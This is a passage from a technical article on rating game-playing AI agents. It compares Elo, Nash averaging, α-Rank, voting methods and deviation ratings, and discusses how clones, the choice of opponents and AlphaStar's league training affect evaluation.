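| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Plain Elo beats Elo2k on five of the eight. Tang and colleagues also count chess and Go as successes for Elo, but TrueSkill, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, has the lowest loss on both.

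A method's total loss can be divided into two parts. The first is the loss that remains even with the model's best possible settings, because the model is wrong. The second, called regret, is the extra loss while the method is still learning those settings. In a cyclic game, the first part is large for Elo, but Elo learns quickly. Its average regret is at most proportional to the square root of the number of players divided by the number of games. The pairwise method can eventually represent any payoff matrix, but for 1,000 players it has to learn 499,500 separate win rates.

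In these experiments, the richer models usually couldn't compete until each player had played about 2,000 games. Elo2k eventually predicted results better than Elo for AlphaStar's 888 agents and in 10-unit Blotto. Chatbot Arena also has plenty of data, but the best Elo2k fit there is hardly better than the best Elo fit, so the results have almost no additional structure for Elo2k's extra parameters to capture.

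The threshold of 1,000 does not apply directly to a test against held-out evaluators. Tang and colleagues count every prediction from the first game, which penalises methods that learn slowly, while an evaluator can fit all the stored results at once. Some of the disadvantage may also come from the faulty updates that *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* describes.

When two agents are closely matched, their observed win rate over n matches has a standard error of about 50 / √n percentage points. Playing more matches reduces this error, but not the error that comes from Elo's model being wrong. If Elo's prediction is off by 16 points, as in the three-player example, about ten matches between the two agents give a better estimate than Elo. If it is off by 3 points, almost 300 matches are needed. This calculation ignores noise in the ratings, which is small if each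 agent has played many opponents.

Elo can predict match results well on average and still rank players in the wrong order. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players in which each player does at least as well against every opponent as any lower-ranked player does. If only four of the ten pairs play, Elo rates the third-best player about 640 points above the second-best, even though the second-best would beat the third-best 60% of the time.

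### Checking the predictions pair by pair

Evaluations in 2026 still often report one number per agent. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates agents in 12 games against frozen pools of entries by human competitors and awards a gold medal for the highest rating. According to the paper, a medal does not show that the agent beats the human leader head-to-head.

*Alpha-Kitten* (Kumar, 2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens and had 50 of them play a round robin. The agent that won the most games ranked only eighth by number of opponents beaten. Elo would also rank that agent first if every pair played equally often. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all trios formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each matchup. Some of these cycles are probably due to noise, because the top agents are close in strength and the study's 1.33 million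 games allow at most about 1,100 for each of the 1,225 pairs.

To find out whether ratings can predict individual matchups in one's own pool, one can test them on matches that the fit has not used:

1. Split each pair's matches at random into two halves, keeping matches with the same random seed together.
2. Fit the ratings to one half.
3. For every pair, compare the predicted win rate p with the observed win rate in the other half.
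4. Divide the difference by √(p × (1 − p) / n), where n is the number of held-out matches for that pair.

With 100 held-out matches per pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the gap in the Go example between Elo's prediction of 0.41 and the measured 0.70 would be almost six standard errors. Among the 78 pairs in a set of 13 evaluators, chance alone produces three or four differences of more than two standard errors, but a difference of more than three standard errors appears in only about one in five such tests. Chance differences will be slightly more frequent in practice because the fitted ratings contain some noise. With five matches per pair, the standard error is about 22 points, so the test would miss all but the largest failures.

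Pooling results across pairs of agents hides Elo's prediction errors. In rock-paper-scissors, Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for every match, and the agent listed first does win half of all matches if the order is random. The pooled results therefore match the predictions, even though the same agent wins every match within each pair.

The evaluator's choice of matches also affects how well Elo ratings predict results. Game Arena's scheduler computes a confidence from the fitted ratings and uses it to cut matches. Plomecka and colleagues describe this confidence as a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. In a cyclic pool, such a scheduler can assign high confidence to the wrong winner and then stop requesting the matches that would reveal the error. A fixed minimum number of matches for every pair prevents this.

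If the ratings have to predict results between agents that have never met, the test should hold out whole pairs, as Bertrand and colleagues did with 20% of their pairs. This is harder because the fit has no direct information about the held-out pairs.

Elo can predict results wrongly because the agents beat each other in a cycle, or because their leads don't add up, as when A's lead over C differs from the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. The observed win rates show which is the case. The size of the errors alone does not, since with three agents and equal numbers of matches, Elo's error is the same size for all three pairs in both cases. Either way, the report should give the observed win rates for the pairs that Elo predicts wrongly. Switching to mElo is worthwhile only if it also predicts the held-out matches better than Elo does.

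## How the choice of opponents changes a ranking

Suppose agents X and Y both play against attacking and defensive evaluators. X beats them 80% and 40% of the time, respectively, while Y beats them 55% and 60% of the time. Which agent ranks higher depends on how many evaluators of each kind are in the set. The Elo ratings below assume that every evaluator has a rating of zero.

| Evaluators | X's average | Y's average | X's Elo | Y's Elo |
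|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacking, one defensive | 60% | 57.5% | 70 | 53 |
| One attacking, three defensive | 50% | 58.75% | 0 | 61 |

When all the evaluators have the same rating, an agent's Elo is its average win rate on another scale, so the Elo ranking of X and Y reverses whenever their ranking by average win rate does. X and Y tie when five-ninths of the evaluators are defensive. Playing more matches would measure the four win rates more precisely but would not show which mixture of evaluators is right.

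The order can reverse only because each agent has the higher win rate against one kind of evaluator. If X had the higher win rate against both kinds, it would rank higher under any mixture of them.

### Clones

A clone is an agent whose results nearly match those of another agent in the pool. Training easily produces clones because neighbouring checkpoints often play alike. Clones distort both round-robin ratings and averages against held-out evaluators.

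Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a cycle. A beats B in 99% of matches, B beats C in 99%, and C beats A in 99%. Each win rate is a lead of about 800 Elo points, so every agent's average lead is zero. Then a copy of C joins the pool:

| Agent | Average lead, one C | Average lead, two copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −200 |
| B | 0 | +200 |
| C (each copy) | 0 | 0 |

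B is now rated 400 points above A, although A still beats B in 99% of their matches. B's rating rose because it beats both copies of C, and A's fell because it loses to both. A maximum-likelihood fit ranks A and B in the same order, but with a smaller gap of about 180 points.

The choice of opponents can change Elo's predictions even in a pool without cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the many close matches against B outweigh the one lopsided result between A and C.

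Adding clones of an agent to the pool affects the ratings to the extent that Elo mispredicts individual matchups. If the ratings predicted every result exactly, they would still do so after the clones were added.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy. It replaces the average over the whole pool with an average over a particular mixture of agents, which it finds by treating the choice of agent as a game:

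1. Convert every win rate in the payoff matrix into a lead, as in the loop condition for Elo.
2. Imagine two players who each choose an agent from the pool. A player's payoff is the lead of their agent over the other player's agent.
3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its choices most evenly.
4. Score each agent by its average lead over the equilibrium mixture.

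No agent can score above zero, because the equilibrium mixture never loses on average. Every agent in the mixture scores exactly zero. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone, and each other agent's score shows how badly it loses to that agent.

In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third. After C is copied, A and B keep their thirds and the two copies of C get a sixth each. The total weight on C's style of play is unchanged, so all four agents score zero. No one has to identify the duplicates for this to work. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend including every available agent, since weak or redundant ones only add computing time.

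They state a theorem that copies of an agent don't change the scores, but there is an exception when the game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose A and B tie, A leads C by 100 points, and B leads C by 200. The most even equilibrium mixes A and B equally, so C scores −150. If a copy of A joins, the most even equilibrium gives A, its copy and B a third each, and C's score rises to −133. Exact ties like this are rare in measured win rates, so the exception will seldom matter.

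A second version of the method compares agents with tasks, and it works equally well for agents and held-out evaluators. One player picks an agent to maximize the win rate, and the other picks an evaluator to minimize it. For X and Y, the equilibrium puts four-ninths of the weight on the attacking evaluator and five-ninths on the defensive one, and both agents score 57.8%. Adding two more copies of the defensive evaluator would split its five-ninths among the three copies without changing the scores. Nash averaging thus removes the reversal by giving X and Y the same score.

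### The costs of Nash averaging

A tie may describe X and Y fairly, but all the agents in an equilibrium tie by construction. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores of 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. They found that the human tied for first place with the best programs, and concluded that AI had not yet surpassed human performance on Atari. The tie is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a human who is far better than the programs at one or two games can enter the equilibrium and tie with them, however badly the human does at the rest.

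The equilibrium can also change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with a cycle in which one link gradually weakens. In a version with win rates, A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C is almost level with A:

| | C beats A 50.5% | C beats A 49.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on A | 50% | 100% |
| Weight on B | under 1% | 0% |
| Weight on C | 50% | 0% |
| Score of A | 0 | 0 |
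| Score of B | 0 | −263 |
| Score of C | 0 | −3 |

B loses 263 points when the result of a single matchup changes by one percentage point, even though B did not play in that matchup. Even 10,000 matches between A and C would leave a standard error of half a percentage point, so noise alone could produce such a drop. Balduzzi and colleagues can guarantee only that the mixture stays nearly unbeatable. If no measured lead is wrong by more than 20 points, a mixture computed from the measurements loses by at most 20 points on average, but the individual weights and scores may be far from the true ones.

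Adding an agent to the comparison can have a similar effect. Suppose Z joins X and Y, and wins 75% of its matches against the attacking evaluator and 70% against the defensive one. The defensive evaluator is now the hardest opponent for the best agent, so it gets all the weight. Z scores 70%, Y 60% and X 40%. X and Y were tied before Z joined, and Y now ranks above X even though neither has played another match. X still has the highest win rate of the three against the attacking evaluator, but that result no longer affects the scores.

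The same thing happens with real benchmarks. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games, and it gave weight to only four of the games. When they added scores for humans and a random player, it again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, the method put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5-turbo, which it beat on most of the other tasks.

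Finally, the equilibrium only covers agents that are in the pool, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn of "garbage in, garbage out". If a pool has several attacking agents and no defensive ones, Nash averaging can prevent the attackers from counting several times, but it cannot test an agent against a defence. The pool still needs a varied set of evaluators.

### Choosing players to replace during training

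The humanoid football study used Nash averaging during training, where some of these drawbacks matter less. Liu and colleagues kept a payoff matrix of the 16 players in each population and updated it as the players trained. They counted a draw as both a win and a loss, and gradually reduced the weight of old results because the players were changing. A player's fitness was its expected win rate against the equilibrium mixture of the population.

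At intervals, the procedure removed the player with the lowest fitness score and replaced it with a copy of another player, chosen at random regardless of score. It also made random changes to some of the copy's training settings, such as the learning rate.

This kind of training keeps producing clones. If it used Elo to find the worst agent, copying an agent would raise the ratings of those that beat it and lower the ratings of those that lose to it. An agent could then lose its place in the population because the opponent it does worst against had been copied. Liu and colleagues chose Nash averaging to avoid this. Ties at the top do no harm here, because the procedure only has to find the worst agent.

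The same score would not show progress on a training curve. Players in the equilibrium always have a fitness of 0.5, the highest possible value, so the best fitness in the population is the same on the first day of training as it is six weeks later. For the published curves, Liu and colleagues used Elo ratings against the 13 held-out evaluators, and these ratings rise as the players improve.

### Ranking by simulated evolution

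Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, take a different approach, borrowed from models of evolution. Their method asks how much time a population would spend using each agent if its members kept copying whatever wins:

1. Start with a population, for example of 50 members, who all use the same agent.
2. Let one member switch to a different agent. Members then compare payoffs in pairs and tend to copy the more successful of the two. A number called α sets how strongly payoffs influence the copying.
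3. Calculate the chance that the new agent takes over the whole population before it dies out.
4. Do this for every pair of agents, and from these chances compute the share of time that the population spends with each agent in the long run. Rank the agents by this share.

If the new agent's payoff exceeds the old one's by d, and the population has m members, the chance of a takeover is

(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd))

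or 1/m if the payoffs are equal. With α = 0.1, 50 members, and payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that always beats the current one takes over 18% of the time. An equally good agent takes over 2% of the time, and one that always loses about once in 100,000 tries.

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α until the ranking stops changing. At that point, the ranking depends on which agent wins each matchup but not on the margin, because an agent that is even slightly weaker than another almost never replaces it. They show this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. The Nash equilibrium assigns the three options probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each a weight of 1/3 because each can be replaced by another.

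α-Rank scores can also change abruptly because they depend on who wins each matchup. In the table above, α-Rank would give A, B and C a third of the total score each if C beat A 50.5% of the time, but would give A the entire score if C beat A 49.5% of the time.

Clones also affect this method's ranking. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, adding a copy of C changes the shares from a third each to 40% for B and 20% for each of the others. Two agents can now displace A, so a population that uses A leaves it twice as quickly. B appears to be the best agent, as it did under simple averaging.

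α-Rank's advantage is that it handles games with more than two players, different roles, or interests that are not strictly opposed. In such games, a Nash equilibrium can be very hard to compute, and there may be several with no clear reason to prefer one. α-Rank always gives a unique answer. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of agent combinations, which limits its use in practice. Six roles with four agents each already make 4,096 combinations.

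Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the method on several sets of agents. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the full version received the entire share, as expected, because it beats all the others. In a harder case, with 56 checkpoints from AlphaZero's chess training, the last checkpoint ranked first with a share of 39%, but one from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, above several later ones. In an earlier simulated football game, whose players had much simpler bodies than the humanoids, six of ten agents kept a share and the results contained many cycles. These examples show that the method gives plausible rankings on real data, but they do not test whether its rankings are more accurate than those of other methods, because none of these pools has a known correct order.

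### Rankings as elections

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which the agents are the candidates and each task is a voter that ranks them. When agents play against each other, each match can be a vote. They then combine the votes using a method from political theory with well-understood properties.

Three of these properties matter for evaluation. An agent is a Condorcet winner if more votes place it above each rival than below it, and a method is Condorcet-consistent if it always elects such an agent. A method is clone-consistent if near-duplicates among the candidates do not change the outcome. Under population consistency, an agent that wins in two separate groups of votes also wins when someone combines them. Lanctot and colleagues compare nine methods, including these:

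| Method | Elects a Condorcet winner | Ignores cloned agents | Population-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place) | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland (number of rivals beaten) | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs and Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method that always names a definite winner can be both Condorcet-consistent and population-consistent. Maximal lotteries avoid this limit because they return probabilities instead of a single winner. The calculation closely resembles Nash averaging in that two players each choose an agent, but the payoff is the number of votes for the first player's agent over the second's, minus the number for the second's over the first's. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents chosen with positive probability at equilibrium and repeat the calculation with the rest, which is Nash clustering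 applied to votes.

Voting needs no common scale, because a task scored in seconds and another scored in points can both produce a ranking. But it ignores the size of a difference. An evaluator against which X wins 51% of games and Y wins 50% counts the same as one against which X wins 99% and Y wins 1%.

Clone consistency also covers only the agents being ranked, not the voters, so the voting methods do not protect against duplicated evaluators. In the opening example, the attacking evaluator would vote for X and the defensive one for Y, which is a tie. With three defensive evaluators, Y wins by three votes to one. Lanctot and colleagues leave out this protection on purpose, because a method that ignores copies of a task also prevents researchers from giving important tasks more weight.

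In their Atari experiments, all nine methods ranked Rainbow first of eight agents, and only A3C changed position relative to the others. They agree here because Rainbow is a Condorcet winner, so the data barely distinguish the methods.

A better test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate and fight for territory. Each game was treated as a vote that ranked its seven players by the number of supply centres they held at the end. The researchers ranked 52,958 human players from about 28,000 of the games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order to that ranking in the other 3,000. Over 50 such splits, Copeland made the fewest errors. Both Copeland and approval voting, which counts how often a player finishes in the top two or three, were significantly better than Elo, but Borda was significantly worse, so the benefit of voting depended on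 the method. The result may not carry over to two-player games, for which Elo was designed.

### The order with the fewest contradictions

Soft Condorcet Optimization, introduced in 2025, rates each agent, as Elo does, but looks for the ranking that the fewest match results contradict. Each match adds a penalty between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the winner is rated far above the loser and close to 1 if the winner is rated far below. The penalties add up to approximately the number of matches won by the lower-rated agent, and a computer can reduce this total by adjusting the ratings in small steps.

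Elo's maximum-likelihood fit also penalises upsets, but its penalty for a single match grows without limit as the rating gap widens, so a few very surprising results can pull the ratings a long way. In Soft Condorcet Optimization, no match can count for more than one upset.

Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization rank the agents differently in the transitive example from the previous section, in which A beats B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Elo puts B first. Soft Condorcet Optimization ranks A first because that order contradicts fewer results. If each pair plays 100 games, the order A, B, C contradicts 45 + 45 + 5 = 95 results, while B, A, C contradicts 55 + 45 + 5 = 105. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, which Elo does not guarantee. As with voting, A's narrow wins are enough to place it above B, even though B beats C far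 more reliably.

On held-out games from the same Diplomacy collection, the method came closer to the best possible ranking than the alternatives tested. That experiment did not include cloned agents. However, the method approximates a voting rule called Kemeny-Young, which Lanctot and colleagues list as not clone-consistent, so adding copies of an agent can probably change the method's rankings too.

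### Clones in games with more than two sides

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends Nash averaging's protection against clones to games with any number of players and any mixture of shared and opposed interests. It replaces the Nash equilibrium with a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator draws one strategy for each player from a known joint distribution, and no player can gain on average by ignoring the mediator and committing to one fixed strategy in advance.

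An agent's deviation rating is the expected change in payoff for a player who does ignore the mediator and always uses that agent. At equilibrium this change is never positive, so the best possible rating is zero. Since many equilibria usually exist, the method has to select among them:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain from deviating as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the agents that reach this largest gain.
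3. Keep those ratings fixed, and make the largest gain among the remaining agents as small as possible.
4. Repeat until every agent has a rating.

Each round is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The ratings are always unique, although different distributions may produce the same gains. Marris and colleagues prove that adding a copy of an agent, or an agent that mixes existing ones at random, does not change the ratings. An agent that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

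In two-player zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, deviation ratings equal Nash averaging ratings up to a constant. When there is more than one equilibrium, deviation ratings are the safer choice. In the earlier example, where A and B tie for first, C gets −200 whether or not the pool contains a copy of A.

Marris and colleagues illustrate the method with a version of rock-paper-scissors that penalises both players heavily for choosing the same option and includes the equilibrium mixture as a fourth strategy. Simple averages rank rock first, then paper, the equilibrium mixture and scissors, while deviation ratings put all four level. When they filled the pool with strategies close to paper, the averages favoured scissors, but the deviation ratings remained tied.

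They also re-rated language models on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, as a game with three players. Two players each choose a model, and the third chooses a task and is rewarded for separating the two models. On data from August 2024, four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was strong on a different task, such as writing code for Anthropic's model and summarising for Google's. Elo and simple averages gave nearly identical results and put the models in a single order. Which answer is more useful depends on the reader, since someone who needs a model for all 18 tasks equally has good reason to prefer the average.

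Their last experiment is the closest to training. For each player in a small game, they started with eight random policies, then repeatedly rated them and replaced the worst quarter with new random ones. They measured how far the surviving policies were from an equilibrium of the full game. Selecting by either average payoff or deviation rating reduced this distance in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings reduced it in a game where interests were not strictly opposed. The experiment used one game of each type and no learning agents, so it is encouraging but limited evidence that deviation ratings would help select agents in a real training run.

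### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | Can a cloned agent change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate or Elo | How well does the agent do against this pool as it stands? | Yes |
| Nash averaging | How well does it do against the hardest mixture of the pool? | Only if there are several equilibria |
| α-Rank | Which agents last if winners keep replacing losers? | Yes |
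| Voting methods | Which agent do most tasks or matches favour? | Depends on the method |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | Which order do the fewest results contradict? | Probably |
| Deviation ratings | How much would a player lose by committing to this agent in a game with any number of sides? | No |

None of the newer methods clearly improves on an average with fixed, published weights for tracking one training run against a dozen or so held-out evaluators. Adding a checkpoint to the comparison can change the equilibrium weights, so a curve based on them may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. Nash averaging and deviation ratings are more useful for large pools that nobody has checked for duplicates, or for selecting agents automatically during training.

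With only a few agents and evaluators, a table of win rates per evaluator is usually better than any single score. Readers can weight the four win rates of X and Y by the opponents they expect. X is the better choice against mostly attacking opponents, and Y is better if more than five-ninths of opponents are defensive.

Differences between agents can also be statistically clearer in the table than in the average. With 100 matches per pairing, X's 2.5-point lead in the average over one evaluator of each kind is only about half a standard error, so it could easily be noise. But X's 25-point lead against the attacking evaluator is almost four standard errors, and Y's 20-point lead against the defensive one is almost three. The data clearly show that the two agents have different strengths, but not which is better on average.

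A table of win rates becomes hard to read with hundreds of opponents, and individual win rates are too noisy if each pair has played only a few matches. In either case, researchers can group the opponents by style and report one win rate per group, as long as they choose the groups before they see how the agents rank.

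## Testing an agent trained in a league

An agent learns to beat the opponents it meets, so the mixture of opponents matters in training as well as in evaluation. League training uses this deliberately. It trains main agents, which should play well against everyone, alongside exploiters, which are meant to find weaknesses in the other agents. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who practise with a player to expose the player's flaws.

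The best-known league produced AlphaStar in 2019. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe how the league worked and how they tested it. Several of their tests revealed differences that Elo ratings did not show.

### How AlphaStar's league worked

StarCraft II players command one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units. The league had 12 learning agents, four for each race. Each started as a copy of an agent trained to imitate human games. At intervals, each learning agent saved a checkpoint, a frozen copy that stayed in the league as an opponent.

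| Kind of agent | Number | Opponents | Restarts from the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past checkpoints, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their older checkpoints if it rarely wins | After every checkpoint it saves |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past checkpoints | After a quarter of the checkpoints it saves |

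An older method, fictitious self-play, trains an agent against all past checkpoints equally often. This prevents it from going round in circles, but it spends many games on opponents that the agent always beats. AlphaStar's league favoured difficult opponents instead. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, its chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent beats 499 past checkpoints 90% of the time, but one exploiter has found a trick and loses to it only 20% of the time. With equal weights, the agent would meet that exploiter in 0.2% of its games and could ignore it with almost no effect on its average. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in 11% of its games.

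However, this rule can waste games against much stronger opponents, because an agent that always loses learns little. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore used the weight x(1 − x), which is highest for even matches.

An exploiter saved a checkpoint when it won more than 70% of its games against its targets or reached its time limit. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second, the limit was roughly 22 hours for a main exploiter and 11 for a league exploiter. Restarting exploiters encouraged variety, since one that continued from its last success would probably refine the same strategy. An exploiter's strategy could be easy to beat and still be useful, as long as it gave the main agents something to defend against. The main agents never restarted, so they could accumulate defences.

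Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and the league ended with almost 900 checkpoints.

### Why one rating was not enough

Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, smaller experiments that changed one part at a time, to find out what each part contributed. These experiments used a single map, with Protoss playing Protoss. The team rated the resulting agents against 57 frozen test agents: 17 that followed particular strategies, plus the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters that the full league had produced for Protoss.

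One comparison left out the exploiters and varied how the main agents chose their opponents:

| Training opponents | Elo | Minimum win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half current agent, half past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,540 | 71% |
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Past versions weighted equally | 1,143 | about 70% |

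The first two rows are only 21 Elo points apart. On AlphaStar's rating curve, which differs slightly from the usual Elo formula, that lead means about a 52% chance of winning.

The last column separates them clearly. It shows the agent's worst win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. For self-play the average was 46%, so the agent typically lost to at least one version it had already replaced. A rating against 57 opponents can easily hide this weakness if few of them play like that version.

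The minimum win rate would be just as misleading on its own. Agents that trained only against past versions forgot barely more than those that trained on the mixture, and could still beat their old opponents, but their Elo was 267 to 397 points lower.

Comparisons of training runs on this measure should use the same number of past versions and the same number of games against each, because noise lowers the minimum observed win rate, and lowers it more when there are more opponents or fewer games. Suppose an agent truly beats each of 50 past versions 75% of the time. If it plays 100 games against each, the lowest of the 50 observed win rates will average about 65%.

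#### Adding the exploiters

A second comparison started from the mixture in the first row above and added the exploiters:

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 Elo points corresponds to a 76% chance of winning on AlphaStar's curve. The last column, relative population performance, shows a far larger improvement. This measure is 50% when two leagues are evenly matched. A score of 6% means that the opposing league had a mixture of agents against which no main agent could win more than 6% of its games on average. Elo cannot show this because it averages over a fixed set of opponents, while relative population performance uses the opposing league's strongest mixture.

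The figure's caption doesn't name the opposing league. It cannot have been the full league itself, because any league scores exactly 50% against itself.

The last column also describes whole leagues, although only the main agents went on to play people. Adding exploiters gives a league more strategies to mix, which can raise its score even if the main agents have not improved. The Elo column shows that the main agents did improve. However, 20 of the 57 test agents were league exploiters from the full league, so main agents trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents. This may account for some of the second gain, from 1,693 to 1,824. It is less likely to explain the first, because the test agents included no main exploiters.

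### Validation agents

Vinyals and colleagues used the 17 strategy-following agents as a held-out test for the full league. They trained these validation agents separately, without exploiters, and made each follow a hand-chosen strategy, such as early flying units or the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive towers next to the enemy's base at the start of the game.

The main text and a figure caption appear to contradict each other. According to the main text, the main agents did better against the validation agents as training went on. According to the caption, the figure shows the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and this proportion rose steadily. Taken literally, the caption would mean that the main agents were getting worse.

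The Methods section resolves the conflict by stating that the validation agents were there to test the league's robustness. The caption presents a rising curve as evidence of robustness, which is correct only if the curve counts the validation agents that the main agents beat, so the caption has swapped the winners and losers.

This measure is coarse. With 17 validation agents, a changed result against one of them moves the curve by about 6 percentage points, and a main agent that wins 81 of 160 games counts the same as one that wins all 160. The average win rate against each validation agent would show improvement earlier and show which strategies remained difficult.

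The opponents' strategies were probably more familiar to the main agents than the opponents themselves. During training, the main agents sometimes received extra rewards for following openings sampled from human games, so they had probably met versions of common human strategies in self-play. The test is therefore good evidence that they could handle known strategies from new opponents, but weaker evidence that they could handle strategies people rarely use.

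### Equilibrium weights and failing exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues also had all the checkpoints play each other in a round robin. According to the *Reporting Summary* (Vinyals, 2019), a form that accompanies the paper, the league analysis used around 130 million games, enough for about 320 between each pair of checkpoints.

At each point in training, the researchers computed the Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix for the checkpoints that existed by then. Most of the equilibrium's weight was on recent checkpoints. Checkpoint 40 entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it.

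This test is useful when a learner may be cycling through the same strategies. In pure rock-paper-scissors, an old rock checkpoint is as good as a new one, so it keeps its share of the weight however long training continues. In the skill-and-style game, checkpoints 0 and 1 have lost their weight by the time checkpoint 4 is added. AlphaStar's league behaved like the second case, which is evidence against large-scale forgetting. But the equilibrium covers only strategies that some member of the league has learned, so if every agent neglects the same defence, the weights will still move steadily towards newer checkpoints.

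The main agents' ratings rose throughout training, while the main exploiters' ratings fell. Vinyals and colleagues took this fall as a sign that the main agents had become harder to exploit, but there are two other possible explanations.

The ratings came from games against the entire league. An exploiter with a narrow trick may beat its target but lose to almost every other agent, so its rating is a poor measure of how well it does its job. The payoff data contain about 3 million strong three-way cycles that involve an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone, so a single rating suits the main agents much better.

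Second, every main exploiter started from the same imitation agent and had at most about 22 hours to train, while its opponent had been training for weeks. Later exploiters could succeed less often simply because they started further behind. A more direct measure would be the share of main exploiters that reached the 70% threshold before time ran out, and how long they took. Even this would cover only weaknesses that an exploiter can find in under a day.

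### Anonymous games against people

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar against opponents from outside the league on the official StarCraft II server. They entered three versions: the imitation agents, the main agents after 27 days of league training, and the final main agents after 44 days. The server assigned the maps and opponents. The opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing AlphaStar.

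The imitation agents averaged 3,699 points on the server's rating scale, higher than 84% of ranked players. The final agents reached 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg.

Each final rating is based on only 30 games. The rating formula gives an agent with a lead of d points a Φ(d/568) chance of winning, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so each rating has a standard error of at least 130 points. Protoss's lead of 227 points over Terran could therefore easily be due to chance, and its lead of 440 over Zerg is about 2.4 standard errors of the difference. The improvement of more than 2,000 points over the imitation agents is not in doubt.

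Vinyals reports that professional players and Blizzard, which makes the game, considered 60 games enough to estimate a professional-level player's rating to within 50 points. By the formula, the standard error after 60 games is still about 92 points. He also counts the three races as three independent experiments. The three races do replicate the test against people, but all three main agents trained in the same league and played one another, so they give little evidence of how much the result would vary if someone trained the whole league again.

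The researchers stopped the 27-day test because AlphaStar had lost its anonymity, though the ratings were still rising. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts. They acknowledge that testing under these conditions measures AlphaStar's strength against opponents who do not know it, and does not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it in repeated play.

An agent can do much better against opponents who play it once than against opponents who play it repeatedly. In *VGC-Bench*, a Pokémon agent fine-tuned with fictitious play won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough successive games. If each of those players had met it only once, on an anonymous ladder, its rating would have looked better.

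### A smaller league that lost its variety

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) followed AlphaStar's training method with far less computing power. Its league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, and the league generated game data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

The main agent kept getting stronger, but in several repetitions it settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. The whole league used few types of units. A curve showing only improvement over earlier checkpoints would not have revealed this lack of variety.

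Restarting exploiters from the imitation agent was part of the problem. At this scale, giving them as many training steps as AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training went on. This supports the second explanation for the falling ratings of AlphaStar's exploiters, since the exploiters here failed for lack of training time even though the main agent was visibly narrow.

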